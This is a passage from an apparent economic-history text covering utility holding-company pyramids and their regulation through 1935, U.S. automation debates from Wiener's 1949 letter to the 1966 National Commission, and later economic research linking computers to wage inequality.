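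That number is shaky, because in their simplest comparison the effect was small enough to be due to chance. Lyon and Wilson also found that output grew more slowly, which is harder to explain than slower building, since companies might have built less only because they had stopped duplicating each other's plants. The evidence favors Bradley on what the commissions did, but it is weaker on why states created them, since legislators may have hoped for more investment and been disappointed.

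### How to control $512 million with $1 million

State commissions regulated the companies that billed customers, but they had much more trouble regulating those companies' owners, which by the 1920s were usually holding companies.

A holding company controls other companies by owning their shares. According to *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (Kent, 1993), supporters said this arrangement let a small-town utility borrow more cheaply, share expert engineers with other towns, and replace an old generator with power from a bigger one. But holding companies also practiced "pyramiding", in which each layer borrowed money to buy control of the layer below.

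Suppose a group of operating companies, which own the generators and wires, has assets of $512 million. It has raised half of this by selling bonds, a quarter by selling nonvoting preferred stock that pays a fixed dividend, and a quarter by selling voting common stock. Someone who buys half of the $128 million in common stock, plus one share, controls the whole group for about $64 million. A holding company can raise that $64 million through the same mix of bonds and stock, and another holding company can then buy control of the first.

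| Layer | Total assets | Common stock, with votes | Cost of half the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating companies | $512 million | $128 million | $64 million |
| Middle holding company | $64 million | $16 million | $8 million |
| Top holding company | $8 million | $2 million | $1 million |

A promoter who spends about $1 million on half of the top company's common stock controls power systems worth $512 million, because each of the three layers divides the cost of control by eight (8 × 8 × 8 = 512). Real promoters could often gain control for less, because small shareholders rarely voted together and a block well short of half was enough.

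Pyramiding also magnified profits and losses. Suppose the bonds pay 5 percent, the preferred stock pays 6 percent, and every company pays out all it earns. If the operating companies earn 6 percent on their assets, their common stock earns 8 percent, the middle company's 16 percent, and the top company's 48 percent. But if the operating companies' earnings drop by a fifth, the middle company has nothing left for its common stock, so the top company receives no income and can't pay the interest on its bonds. The top company can then go bankrupt even though the operating companies are still profitable.

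The promoter could make money more safely by owning a separate service company that sold management or engineering to the operating companies. If it overcharged them by $1 million and their profits fell by that amount, the promoter would bear half of half of half of the loss, or $125,000, and keep the whole $1 million. If the state commission let them add the fee to customers' bills, the promoter would lose nothing.

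The commissions could rarely stop this. Legally, a holding company was not a utility, and it was often in another state, where the Constitution limited the commissions' powers. They also had very little money. Bradley cites an estimate that 39 states together spent less than $5 million in 1926 on regulating utilities of every kind. A company could spend more on one rate dispute than the commission had for the year, and then pass the legal costs on to its customers.

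Control was also quickly becoming more concentrated. In 1924, all the operating companies that belonged to holding companies together produced 74.6 percent of American electricity, according to Kent. By the late 1920s, the 16 largest holding-company groups alone controlled more than 75 percent of the country's generation. Insull chaired boards that controlled utilities in 32 states, according to the encyclopedia article *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*.

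### Superpower and Giant Power

Meanwhile, engineers were planning to join local systems into regional grids. In 1921 the engineer William S. Murray completed a government survey of a "superpower" network between Boston and Washington. He calculated how much coal and money the region would save if its power stations shared their output. The planners treated the grid as a technical matter and generally left it to private companies, so they had little reason to ask how much of the saving would reach customers.

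Gifford Pinchot, a progressive Republican who became governor of Pennsylvania in January 1923, asked that question. He set up a Giant Power Survey under Morris Cooke, a former Philadelphia official whose city administration had taken the local electric company to court in 1914. *It is the finest piece of government work that I know of* (Sholdice, 2014) describes a plan with much the same engineering as superpower, with huge stations near the coal mines feeding a shared network. But the plan also called for lower rates, especially for small customers, and for power lines to farms. Private companies would still own most of the system, under much stricter regulation.

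Pinchot had asked the legislature for $50,000 for the survey and got $35,000. Cooke couldn't afford his own study of what it cost to supply a farm, so his staff wrote to Ontario's public power commission for its rates, its wiring rules and photographs of its rural lines. At the time, NELA was campaigning in the United States against the Ontario system. Cooke proposed a committee of twenty or thirty eminent people to correct the record, but the head of the Ontario commission replied that he had no legal authority to pay for it.

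Pinchot presented the Giant Power report in 1925 and warned that if the public didn't control electric power, its owners would control the public. Johnson had told Cleveland almost the same thing two decades earlier. The Pennsylvania legislature blocked the plan.

Pinchot, governor again, recalled in his *First Message to the General Assembly* (1931) that in 1925 the people had been "little informed and less interested" in what utilities charged them and in the companies' political power. By 1931, he said, few questions were more widely discussed.

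This testimony is useful, but it comes from a politician who was explaining an old defeat and asking for a new investigation. Pennsylvanians must have known about disputes over electric rates, since Philadelphia had gone to court over them. They may have had less reason to care, because electricity was getting cheaper. The average American household paid about 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1932, roughly a third of the price at the start of the century. A customer whose price falls from 9 cents to 6 can't easily know that it could have fallen to 4. The Depression then made bills harder to pay.

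### The Federal Trade Commission opens the books

The first federal inquiry came in 1925, 43 years after Pearl Street opened, when the Senate asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whether General Electric had a monopoly. The FTC investigated for two years, found that General Electric's profit margin was an unremarkable 8 percent, and drew no major policy conclusions.

In 1928 the Senate ordered a much broader investigation of holding companies. Several progressive senators wanted to hold the hearings themselves because they doubted that the FTC could untangle the finances. In its own history of the inquiry, the FTC says it won them over. Its accountants and engineers worked from the companies' records, and over seven years it published 96 volumes.

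The investigators first examined the industry's propaganda in schools, colleges and the press, according to Time's *Power Probe*, written three years into the inquiry. NELA's members produced more than 90 percent of the country's electricity, so it could draw on almost the whole industry. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whose work DeSmog (2023) summarizes, count NELA's efforts in the 1920s among the largest propaganda campaigns any industry had run. In May 1931 the *New York Times* put the utilities' ties to newspapers on its front page five times.

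A case from Cleveland shows how hard it could be for readers to know whom to trust. In 1927, Howell Wright, the city's utilities director, reported favorably on the finances and prospects of the city's power plant. Three years later, after losing his job, he called the plant obsolete in a magazine that private utilities helped fund.

Nobody knows how many people such articles persuaded. The campaign's main effect may have been to make public ownership seem like a failure or a step toward socialism, so that people who disliked their power company saw no better choice. It can't have kept the whole conflict secret, because NELA had set up its public relations committee in 1921 in response to criticism.

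In the second phase, on finances, the FTC found profits that the commissions had been unable to see. Those on services sold to operating companies ran in some cases from 50 percent to over 300 percent of the services' cost. The FTC concluded that utility holding companies had so far done the public more harm than good. It also described how they had escaped regulation by having operating companies sign their real work over to them, which left the states with authority over "a hollow corporate shell".

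These findings are the closest thing to an accepted measurement of the conflict, but they cover specific abuses. The FTC did not calculate how much extra the average household had paid.

### The 1935 Act and power lines for farms

Insull's largest holding company, Middle West Utilities, went into receivership in April 1932. Time wrote that the crash had exposed the looting of operating companies by their owners. The crash also hurt many stockholders who had never worried about their electric bills. Operating utilities had come through the Depression better than most industries, so the main problem was the holding company structure above them, much as in the worked example.

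President Franklin Roosevelt, who had complained about utility regulation as governor of New York, signed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in August 1935. Congress's stated aim, still in the U.S. Code (1997), was the "elimination of public-utility holding companies" except where the Act allowed them. Holding companies had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which could forbid overpriced service contracts between related companies. From 1938, each group had to shrink to a single connected system, with some exceptions. A companion law gave another federal agency power over wholesale electricity sales between states.

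Between 1938 and 1955, the breakup reduced 214 holding companies controlling 922 electric and gas utilities to 25 companies controlling 171. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*, Congress did not repeal the Act until 2005.

Bradley thinks that Congress was only repairing the damage from earlier regulation. State laws had given utilities captive customers, and the holding companies were built to profit from them in ways the states couldn't control. This is a fair point, since a utility with competitors would have found it harder to pass on inflated fees. He also argues that the FTC contradicted itself by finding that both customers and investors lost money, since overcharging customers should have benefited investors. But the promoter in the example can profit at the expense of both groups by collecting all of the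 fees while bearing only an eighth of the operating companies' losses.

Congress acted faster than the 53 years from Pearl Street to the Act suggest. In the 1880s a power station served a few city blocks, so the city council was the natural place to fight over it. The giant interstate groups came to dominate only in the 1920s, about a decade before the Act. Each time the companies outgrew one level of government, their critics had to make their case again at the next.

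Farmers, by contrast, complained that they couldn't get electricity at all. In 1932 more than 80 percent of urban homes had it, but only 11 percent of farms did. Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935 and chose Morris Cooke to run it. The next year Congress wrote the agency into law and provided loans for power lines that farmers could build and own through cooperatives. The share of farms with electricity reached 35 percent by 1941 and almost 80 percent by 1950, a quarter century after Cooke's plan had failed in Pennsylvania.

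## An early warning set aside: computers and automation, 1949–1966

The first warning about computers came about two years before the first commercial machines reached customers. In August 1949, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to the head of the American auto workers' union that computers would soon be able to run a factory. He worried about how many jobs would remain and on what terms people would work. Over the next seventeen years, Congress and a national commission took up the number of jobs but mostly dropped the question of terms.

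### Wiener's offer to the auto workers

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had worked on automatic aiming for antiaircraft guns during the Second World War. In Wiener (1948), *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, he described the fast computer as an ideal "central nervous system" for automatic machinery. The next year a large corporation asked him whether it should start making such control equipment.

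He explained his answer to Walter Reuther, the union's president, in Wiener (1949), *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*. The technical advice was easy to give. The company should build a small, cheap, fast computer and connect it to photoelectric cells and thermometers to register what was happening on the factory floor. The computer's output would turn shafts that moved the machinery, and sensors would report the shafts' position back so that the computer could correct its errors. Programming it for a particular job would take skill, but a manufacturer could mass-produce the machine. Wiener thought this would lead to "the factory without employees", and gave the automobile assembly line as an example.

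He refused to advise the company, but he knew that his refusal would achieve little because other engineers would soon have the same idea. So he offered to help the union with either of two plans, without payment. It could go into the business of making these machines and keep the profits for an organization that served workers, or it could try to suppress the idea altogether.

In the letter, Wiener guessed that a critical situation for jobs would arise in ten to twenty years. He thought a war could bring large-scale industrial unemployment within two years, if employers rushed to replace the workers who had gone into the services. He also argued that machines would affect bargaining power because they were like slaves, and workers who compete with slave labor "must accept the conditions of work of slave labor". In the wage formula from the first section, this is the case in which the employer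 gains an alternative worth m, and the wage falls even though nobody loses a job.

The Korean War began ten months later, but unemployment was only about 3 percent when it ended. The war required a much smaller mobilization than the Second World War, so it was not quite the test Wiener had in mind. His longer deadline was 1969, when unemployment was about 3.5 percent. He was wrong about the number of jobs, at least on the schedule he gave. Unemployment figures can't show whether he was right about working conditions.

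Wiener also tried to reach the public. The *New York Times* commissioned an essay from him in 1949, "The Machine Age", and asked for two rewrites but did not print it at the time, according to Gizmodo's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted the Computerized World*. The newspaper published a long excerpt in 2013. Wiener predicted that the new machines could make the routine factory worker "not worth hiring at any price". If factory owners kept valuing people as they did, he expected "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty".

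Many people heard Wiener's warning, even though his essay went unprinted and his letter was private. He repeated it in a popular book in 1950, predicting unemployment that would make the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". His biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, in Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener*, report that people at the time thought this overblown. But Time's *Science*, an article on a management dinner in his honor, described him as a prophet whom hardheaded businessmen listened to. Many of them agreed that his revolution had already started.

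### Nine days of hearings in 1955

The auto workers' union never went into the machine business, but in October 1955 Reuther warned a congressional committee about automation. He described an automatic engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. According to Time's *Automation*, he foresaw electronic controls running "entire plants, offices or departments" and warned of mass unemployment if the government didn't plan for them.

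Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of US Steel, called such fears "just plain silly" in a speech the next day. Telephone companies had been installing dial phones for years, he said, yet the number of telephone operators had grown by 79 percent between 1940 and 1950. The number of accountants had grown by 71 percent while businesses were buying electronic office machines. These were good arguments against fears of mass unemployment, but the totals didn't show what had become of the 76 workers whom the engine-block line no longer needed. Such totals hadn't shown the losses of telephone operators between the wars either.

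A subcommittee led by Representative Wright Patman of Texas held nine days of hearings and heard more than twenty witnesses. It published its findings in November 1955 in the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change*. The members called the hearings the first congressional recognition of automation. This first official inquiry came only four years after the first commercial computers, and the subcommittee asked surprisingly good questions.

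| What the subcommittee asked about | What it concluded |
|---|---|
| Displacement of workers | Only a small though conspicuous fraction of the labor force would be directly involved, but older workers could suffer badly |
| Shifts in mass purchasing power | No finding, beyond the need to maintain it |
| Division of the gains in productivity | Americans could choose between more leisure and more goods, and should share the gains widely |
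| Large firms against small ones | Large firms might have some advantage, but the evidence was inconclusive |
| Private investment | No clear finding, though firms should consider employment when they time their investments |

The third question came closest to the issue of bargaining power. The subcommittee answered it as if the country were deciding together how to spend a windfall. It hoped for "enlightened collective bargaining" and reminded the better-paid industries not to take longer weekends before poorer Americans had received their share. But it did not estimate how the gain was being divided between wages and profits.

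The subcommittee was pleased to report that "not a single witness raised a voice in opposition" to automation. But the union leaders and executives who testified still disagreed. The unions wanted protection for people who lost their jobs, and they expected much shorter working weeks than the industrialists did. A union president can welcome a machine and still fight over who gets the savings, just as the Swedish strikers of the 1910s had asked for higher pay and left the motors alone. The subcommittee also admitted that it had passed over "normal differences in emphasis" among its own members so that they could agree on a report.

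The members worried most about a threatened shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers. Witnesses told them that the Soviet Union was graduating engineers nearly twice as fast as the United States. The members saw no need for major economic legislation, because the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to promoting employment. But they asked companies to treat retraining as one of the costs of automation, and federal agencies to collect better statistics on productivity and on shifts between occupations. They also noted that the prosperity of 1955 was making the adjustment easier, and warned that a recession could make it much more painful.

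### The offices that seemed safe

The subcommittee's worst guess was about which workers computers would affect. It expected little change for people in the professions and services, and nearly as little for those in trade, finance, entertainment and government.

This is odd, because the subcommittee had heard evidence to the contrary. It had studied data processing and office work as one of its six cases, and the president of the office workers' union had testified. Its own list of fast-changing fields included the processing of bank paperwork. It also mentioned layoffs that took place in government offices during the hearings. The Census Bureau, whose director also testified, had been the first American customer for a commercial computer, in 1951.

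The members may have had factories in mind. They tried to define automation broadly enough to include computers, but the dictionary-style definition they quoted was about handling parts between stages of production. The memorable examples, such as 41 workers replacing 117, also came from factories. It is easier to picture a machine replacing a worker when it moves engine blocks than when it adds up a payroll.

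Payrolls, however, suited the computers of the time well. Banks, insurance companies and government agencies had to make the same simple calculations on thousands of records, and they became some of the most important early customers. In the mid-1960s, government statisticians still expected that between 1964 and 1975 clerical jobs would grow by about 36 percent, jobs in finance, insurance and real estate by 26 percent, and government jobs by 54 percent.

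If "affected" meant losing one's job, then, the subcommittee's judgment was reasonable for the next two decades. But an office can hire more people while computers take over part of each person's work, and economists later linked the spread of computers in such work to widening pay gaps. Because the subcommittee counted these workers as safe, it gave no reason to watch their wages.

### Retraining and the Triple Revolution

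The subcommittee had promised to keep reviewing the subject, and in 1960 a successor subcommittee published *New Views on Automation*, a volume of expert papers. Unemployment had been 2.9 percent in 1953 and 4.3 percent in 1957, and it reached 5.6 percent at the end of 1960. Each boom left more people out of work than the last, and many Americans blamed automation.

Congress responded in 1962 with the Manpower Development and Training Act, which paid for retraining unemployed workers. It was the first major federal law to deal with automation and came 11 years after the first commercial computers. It was weak as a binding response because it committed public money but required nothing of the employers who installed the machines. Studies soon found that the training was worth more than it cost, but the program was small, its allowances were lower relative to wages than those in Europe, and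 some states barred people from drawing unemployment insurance while they trained.

In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The signers thought cybernation would allow almost unlimited production with very few workers, so wages could no longer be the main way to divide what the economy produced. They proposed that everyone have a right to an adequate income, with or without a job.

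The memorandum dealt directly with who would get the gains from computers, which the 1955 subcommittee had barely done. But its case for a guaranteed income depended on the prediction that jobs would disappear, so anyone who doubted the prediction could ignore the rest. Wiener, who died that month, shared the prediction and wrote in his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural".

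Congress had been considering a commission on automation since the previous summer. Senator Jacob Javits had proposed one in a 1963 resolution, which is included in the record of a July 1964 hearing, *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare, 1964). The resolution described the displacement of workers as a major problem, "particularly in view of the current level of general unemployment". Javits wanted the commission to find out how fast technology was changing, which workers it was displacing and what was keeping them from finding new jobs. He also wanted it to recommend ways to share the costs of change, but the resolution included no question about how the gains would be divided between wages and profits.

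### The Commission's arithmetic

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. Its 14 members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and several company heads. They met for two days a month from January 1965 and published their report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966.

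In 1966 the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress rejected the idea that the country was about to face "a glut of productivity" that would make paid work obsolete. "The Triple Revolution" had made roughly that claim. If it were true, output per hour of work should have been rising very fast. It had grown by about 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2 percent a year since 1947. Excluding agriculture, the growth rate had risen only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. Technology was changing faster than before, but not fast enough to count as a sharp break.

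Why, then, had unemployment risen? The Commission's answer was a piece of arithmetic. If each worker produces more every year, the economy needs fewer workers to make the same output. If the labor force is also growing, there are more people looking for work. Shorter hours offset some of this, because they spread the work among more people. To keep unemployment from rising, total output therefore has to grow by at least

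growth in output per hour + growth in the labor force − decline in hours worked.

The Commission expected output per hour to grow by about 2.8 percent a year and the labor force by 1.9 percent, while working hours had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent. Unemployment would therefore rise if total spending by people, companies and governments grew by less than about 4.35 percent a year (2.8 + 1.9 − 0.35), even without unusual technological change.

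Output grew by only 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960. The Commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. After 1960 growth sped up to more than 4.5 percent a year, helped by a large tax cut in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965. Companies kept installing new machines during those five years, so the machines were unlikely to have caused the earlier unemployment. The Commission wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and blamed the unemployment on "passive public policy".

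Some people objected that the new jobs required too much education for the workers who had lost the old ones. The Commission replied by comparing the labor market to a line of job seekers, with those employers most want at the front. When employers need few workers, they can insist on a diploma even for jobs that don't require one, and the least educated stay at the back. When demand rises, employers have to hire from further back in the line.

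The boom of 1965 made it possible to test this. If machines had made less educated workers unemployable, the boom should have helped them least. In fact it helped them most:

| Education | Unemployment before | Unemployment in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight years of school or less | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| High school graduates | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| College graduates | 1.5% | 1.4% |

This is strong evidence about unemployment in the mid-1960s. It shows that employers would hire these workers, but not at what wage, or whether computers would later make the workers less valuable.

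The Commission thought that full employment would not protect everyone. It calculated that if nonwhite workers kept the same share of each occupation that they had in 1964, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate, because they held so few of the jobs in growing occupations. It also accepted that displaced workers were likely to have lower wages and lose their seniority "under the best of circumstances", but it had no good measure of how much they lost.

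### Public jobs, an income floor and an abstention

For people at the back of the hiring line, the Commission proposed that the government act as an employer of last resort. It recommended starting with about $2 billion, enough for 500,000 full-time jobs in places such as hospitals, schools and parks. It estimated that public services could use more than 5 million people with relatively low skills.

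For those who couldn't work, the Commission proposed a minimum family income. The welfare system of the time usually reduced a family's payment by a dollar for every dollar it earned, which gave people on welfare little reason to take a job. The Commission asked Congress to study a "negative income tax", under which the payment would shrink by only part of what the family earned. If it shrank by 50 cents for each dollar, a family that earned an extra $100 would be $50 better off. Estimates of the cost ranged from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending on how high the minimum was.

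Congress adopted neither proposal at the time. It paid for public jobs in the 1970s, after unemployment had risen again, and ended that program in the early 1980s. President Nixon proposed an income floor for families with children in 1969, and the House of Representatives passed it, but the Senate did not. In 1972 Congress created a national income floor, but only for people who were old, blind or disabled. The Commission had also pointed out that the United States was the only industrialized country where a company could close a large plant without notice. Congress first required 60 days' notice in 1988.

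Thomas Watson Jr., the chairman of IBM, the largest computer manufacturer, became a member in July 1965 after another member died. He took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from any of the report's recommendations that involved computers, because IBM made and sold them.

The recommendations that involved computers were mostly about buying and using more of them, for example to match workers with vacancies across the country, or to help hospitals and schools. By abstaining, Watson avoided appearing to seek business for his own company. There is no sign that he disagreed with the other members about automation, or that he kept them from looking into what computers did to workers. But his abstention does show that the recommendations treated computers mainly as useful equipment.

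### How many jobs, and on what terms

Unemployment was 5.1 percent when Congress created the Commission and 4.0 percent when the members finished their report. Officials were starting to worry about inflation and the cost of the war in Vietnam. The chairman, the economist Howard Bowen, insisted that the issues were as urgent as they had been a year earlier. That was hard to argue, because Congress had asked mainly about unemployment, which had since fallen, and the Commission had answered that machines weren't to blame for its general level.

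The Commission was right about the number of jobs. It forecast that 88.7 million Americans would be working in 1975 if the government kept demand high. The actual figure was about 86 million, during a deep recession caused much more by oil prices and inflation than by computers.

In December 1966, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books praised many of the Commission's proposals but thought it had avoided the most important question. He asked readers to imagine a commission of horses in 1907, when the first automobiles were on the roads. The number of horses and the amount of oats per horse had both been growing for as long as anyone could remember. The horses' commission would have projected these trends forward and recommended more spending to keep every horse employed. As tractors replaced horses on farms, official statistics would even have shown a large rise in output per horse. No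 amount of government spending could have saved the horses' jobs, although any horse that owned stocks and bonds would have done well.

The comparison is unfair in some ways, since horses can't learn a new trade or vote. The reviewer himself said that voters would never let people suffer the same fate. But his main concern, which applied even if jobs didn't disappear, was how workers and the owners of capital would divide the national income, and how new technology would change their "relative bargaining strength". He thought the Commission had left this out because it was determined to reach general agreement.

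The report partly supports him. President Johnson had asked the members to consider the proper length of the working day, week and year. They spent many hours on it, couldn't agree, and decided there was no point in describing their differences. In a chapter on working conditions, they said workers should have some share in planning the changes that affected their jobs. But they left companies and unions to work this out voluntarily, and two of the business members still objected to any improvement in working conditions that reduced productivity. The Commission discussed skills at length and control over work briefly, but it left out how workers and owners would divide the gains.

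There was some excuse for this. Wages had been rising for most Americans since the war, and Congress had asked the Commission to look only ten years ahead. The members believed that a major invention needed about five years after its first commercial use to have a large effect on the economy. Computers took much longer, and didn't reach 1 percent of the capital in the typical sector until 1971. If the Commission had looked for the effect of computers on wages in 1965, it would probably have found very little.

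But the question was not new. Wiener had raised it in his 1949 letter to Reuther, and Patman had included it in his list. Reuther signed the Commission's report in 1966. He and four other members added a comment regretting that the report lacked a "tone of urgency" and saying that the remaining obstacles were essentially political.

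## How economists linked computers to unequal wages

In the mid-1970s, about a decade after the National Commission reported on automation, some American economists thought the country had too many college graduates. College graduates' pay advantage over high school graduates was shrinking, and in 1976 the economist Richard Freeman published *The Overeducated American*. The wage figures gave no sign that computers were making educated workers more valuable.

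Around 1980 the trend reversed. Krueger (1991) reports in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* that college graduates earned 38 percent more than high school graduates in 1979 and 55 percent more in 1989. By then economists mostly agreed that American pay had become more unequal, but some blamed foreign competition and others blamed computers.

### A trend hidden by too many graduates

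Katz and Murphy, in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (1992), explained both the fall and the rise with one simple model. They treated college and high school graduates as two kinds of labor, whose relative price depends on supply and demand. Fitting this model to 25 years of wage data gave them roughly the following equation:

yearly growth in graduates' relative wage = 3.3% − 0.709 × yearly growth in their relative supply.

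If the relative supply of college graduates had stayed the same, their relative wage would have risen by 3.3 percent a year. Each 1 percent increase in that supply lowered their relative wage by about 0.709 percent, so the two effects cancel when supply grows by about 4.7 percent a year (3.3 ÷ 0.709). Supply grew faster than that in the 1970s, as the baby boom generation left college, and graduates' relative wage fell. In the 1980s supply grew more slowly and their relative wage rose.

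Employers' demand for graduates was therefore probably rising in the 1970s too, even while graduates' pay advantage over other workers was shrinking. To see this in 1976, an economist would have had to work out what graduates would have earned if there had been fewer of them.

But the 3.3 percent is only a trend over time. Katz and Murphy found that jobs had shifted toward industries and occupations that employed more graduates and women, but their equation included no measure of computers. Anything that steadily raised demand for graduates would have produced the same number.

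Many economists thought the main cause was skill-biased technological change, meaning new technology that raises employers' demand for skilled workers relative to others. Autor, Katz and Krueger later found some support for this in data from 1940 to 1996 (*Computing Inequality*, 1998). Most of the growth in demand for graduates, especially after 1970, came from industries hiring a more educated workforce than before. If imports had been the main cause, one would expect more of that growth to come from the decline of industries that employed many workers with less education. The shift toward educated workers was also faster in industries that used computers more, though those industries might have hired more graduates for other reasons.

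### Computer users and pencil users

Krueger looked for more direct evidence. In October 1984 and October 1989, the government's monthly household survey asked people whether they used a computer at work. The share who did rose from 24.6 to 37.4 percent, and college graduates were much more likely to use one than high school graduates were. Krueger then compared the hourly pay of users and nonusers, making the two groups more alike at each step. These are his results for 1989:

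| What Krueger held equal | Extra pay of computer users |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% |
| Education, experience, sex, union membership and other traits | 20.6% |
| The same traits and 8 broad occupations | 17.6% |
| The same traits and 44 narrower occupations | 13.9% |
| The same traits, the 44 occupations and 48 industries | 11.4% |

Krueger put the premium at about 10 to 15 percent. He also estimated that the spread of computers explained one-third to one-half of the increase in the return to education, by calculating how much smaller the increase would have been after accounting for computer use. A leading journal published the study two years later, as Krueger (1993).

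The wage premium for computer users may exist because employers give computers to people who would have been well paid anyway. If so, Krueger argued, the premium should have fallen as computers reached more ordinary workers, since companies would presumably start with their best. Instead it rose slightly between 1984 and 1989. He also found that the premium was 20.4 percent for nonunion workers but only 7.8 percent for union members. This finding got less attention than the main result, but it is some evidence that unions could limit how much a technology widened pay gaps.

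In *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, DiNardo and Pischke (1997) made the same kind of comparison with three large German surveys that also asked about other tools. German computer users earned about as large a premium as American ones. But people who used calculators, telephones or pencils, or who sat down at work, earned roughly similar premiums, with pencil users earning more than 10 percent extra.

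Almost everyone can use a pencil, so employers had no reason to pay extra for the skill. People who used pencils at work were paid more because they had better jobs, and the same could be true of people who used computers. The result shows that Krueger's method would have found a premium even if computers had no effect on wages, though it doesn't rule out an effect. In a German survey from 1998–99, the pencil premium had disappeared while the computer premium remained, so the comparison weakened Krueger's finding slightly less than it first seemed to.

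A larger problem is that computers can affect the pay of people who don't use them. If a bank installs a machine that does the work of ten bookkeepers and they look for jobs elsewhere, Krueger's comparison counts them as nonusers. Their lower pay then widens the gap between users and nonusers, which looks like a reward for using computers. If wages fall equally for both groups, the comparison doesn't detect the change. His study could therefore have overstated or understated the effect of computers on pay. It also had little other research to support it. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a paper from the Levy Economics Institute, called Krueger's study virtually the only direct evidence that computers had changed the wage structure.

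### The rise came before most of the computers

The Levy paper also objected that most of the growth in inequality since 1979 came in the early 1980s, too early for computers to be the main cause. Krueger's own figures partly support this. In 1984, fewer than 10 percent of American workplaces had a personal computer. By 1989, after most of the increase in inequality, more than 35 percent did. But a quarter of workers were already using some kind of computer in 1984, and banks and insurance companies had been buying large ones since the 1950s.

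Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, extended the objection to the 1990s. Overall wage inequality leveled off even as computers kept improving and the internet reached most offices, which is hard to explain if better computers caused inequality. Skill-biased technological change also failed to explain what happened to the pay gaps between men and women and between black and white workers.

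Changes in the federal minimum wage match the timing of rising wage inequality better than the spread of computers does. Congress left the minimum at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while consumer prices rose by almost half, so it lost about a third of its purchasing power. Inequality grew fastest in those years, especially at the bottom of the wage distribution.

David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney replied in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2008), using data from 1963 to 2005. They found limited support for the idea that the increase was a single episode in the early 1980s, and pointed out that the overall figure combined two trends. The gap between low-paid and middle-paid workers widened sharply in the early 1980s and then stopped growing, while the gap between middle-paid and highly paid workers kept growing for a quarter of a century. A lower minimum wage can help explain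 the first trend but not the second, because hardly anyone in the top half of earners is paid close to the minimum.

Their reply weakened the minimum wage explanation and also changed the technology explanation. If computers had simply raised the pay of more skilled workers, the wage gap between workers in the middle and workers at the bottom should have kept growing, but it had stopped growing by the end of the 1980s.

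### From skilled workers to routine tasks

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had already offered an explanation for this in 2003, in a paper on the skill content of technological change. They asked which tasks a computer could do, rather than which workers were skilled. The computers of the time followed explicit rules, so they were good at routine tasks, such as adding up a payroll or checking forms against a list. They were bad at tasks whose rules nobody could write down, which include both highly paid work, like arguing a legal case, and badly paid work, like cleaning a hotel room.

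On this account, computers reduce the demand for bookkeepers and assembly workers in the middle of the pay scale. They help managers and engineers, who can do more with cheap computing, and have little direct effect on cleaners. The account also explains why the congressional subcommittee of 1955 was wrong to expect little change in offices. Much of a bookkeeper's work consisted of following rules, although it looked safer than a machinist's because it was clean and required some education.

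To test the idea, Autor, Levy and Murnane used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which Labor Department examiners had rated what workers did in thousands of occupations. They matched the 1977 and 1991 editions to employment data for 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined, and nonroutine thinking and dealing with people increased, most quickly in the industries that adopted computers fastest. They calculated that these changes could explain about 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations; a secretary, for example, might type less and organize more.

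This evidence is better than Krueger's in one important way, because it doesn't depend on whether a particular worker had a computer. But it mainly shows what work people did, and the 60 percent refers to the demand for graduates, not the whole rise in wage inequality. Economists still had to show that the people who used to do the routine work were the ones whose pay fell behind.

### How to measure a group's lost tasks

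Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, tried to show this for the whole American workforce. Their model works as follows:

1. Producing anything requires many tasks, and a firm gives each task to whichever kind of worker or machine can do it most cheaply.
2. Automation makes machines better or cheaper at some tasks, so firms transfer those tasks from workers to machines.
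3. The workers who used to do them have to compete for the tasks that are left, which lowers their wages compared with everyone else's.
4. Some of them move into work that other groups had been doing, and so pass on part of the loss.
5. Meanwhile, production becomes cheaper, which tends to raise output and everyone's wages.

A group's real wage can fall if the third step outweighs the fifth. In the older supply-and-demand model, better technology for graduates would normally raise other workers' pay too, only by less. That model therefore has trouble explaining why men without a high school diploma earned less in real terms in 2016 than in 1980.

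Nobody has a list of every task that a machine took over, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to estimate each group's losses indirectly. They divided the workforce into 500 groups by sex, education, age, race and whether people were born in the United States. Their *Supplement* to the published version (2022) gives the formula. For each industry, they multiplied three numbers:

- the share of the group's pay that came from the industry, which is close to its share of the group's employment;
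- how concentrated the group was in the industry's routine jobs, where 1 means the same as the industry's average; and
- the percentage by which automation reduced the industry's labor share.

The sum over all industries is the group's task displacement.

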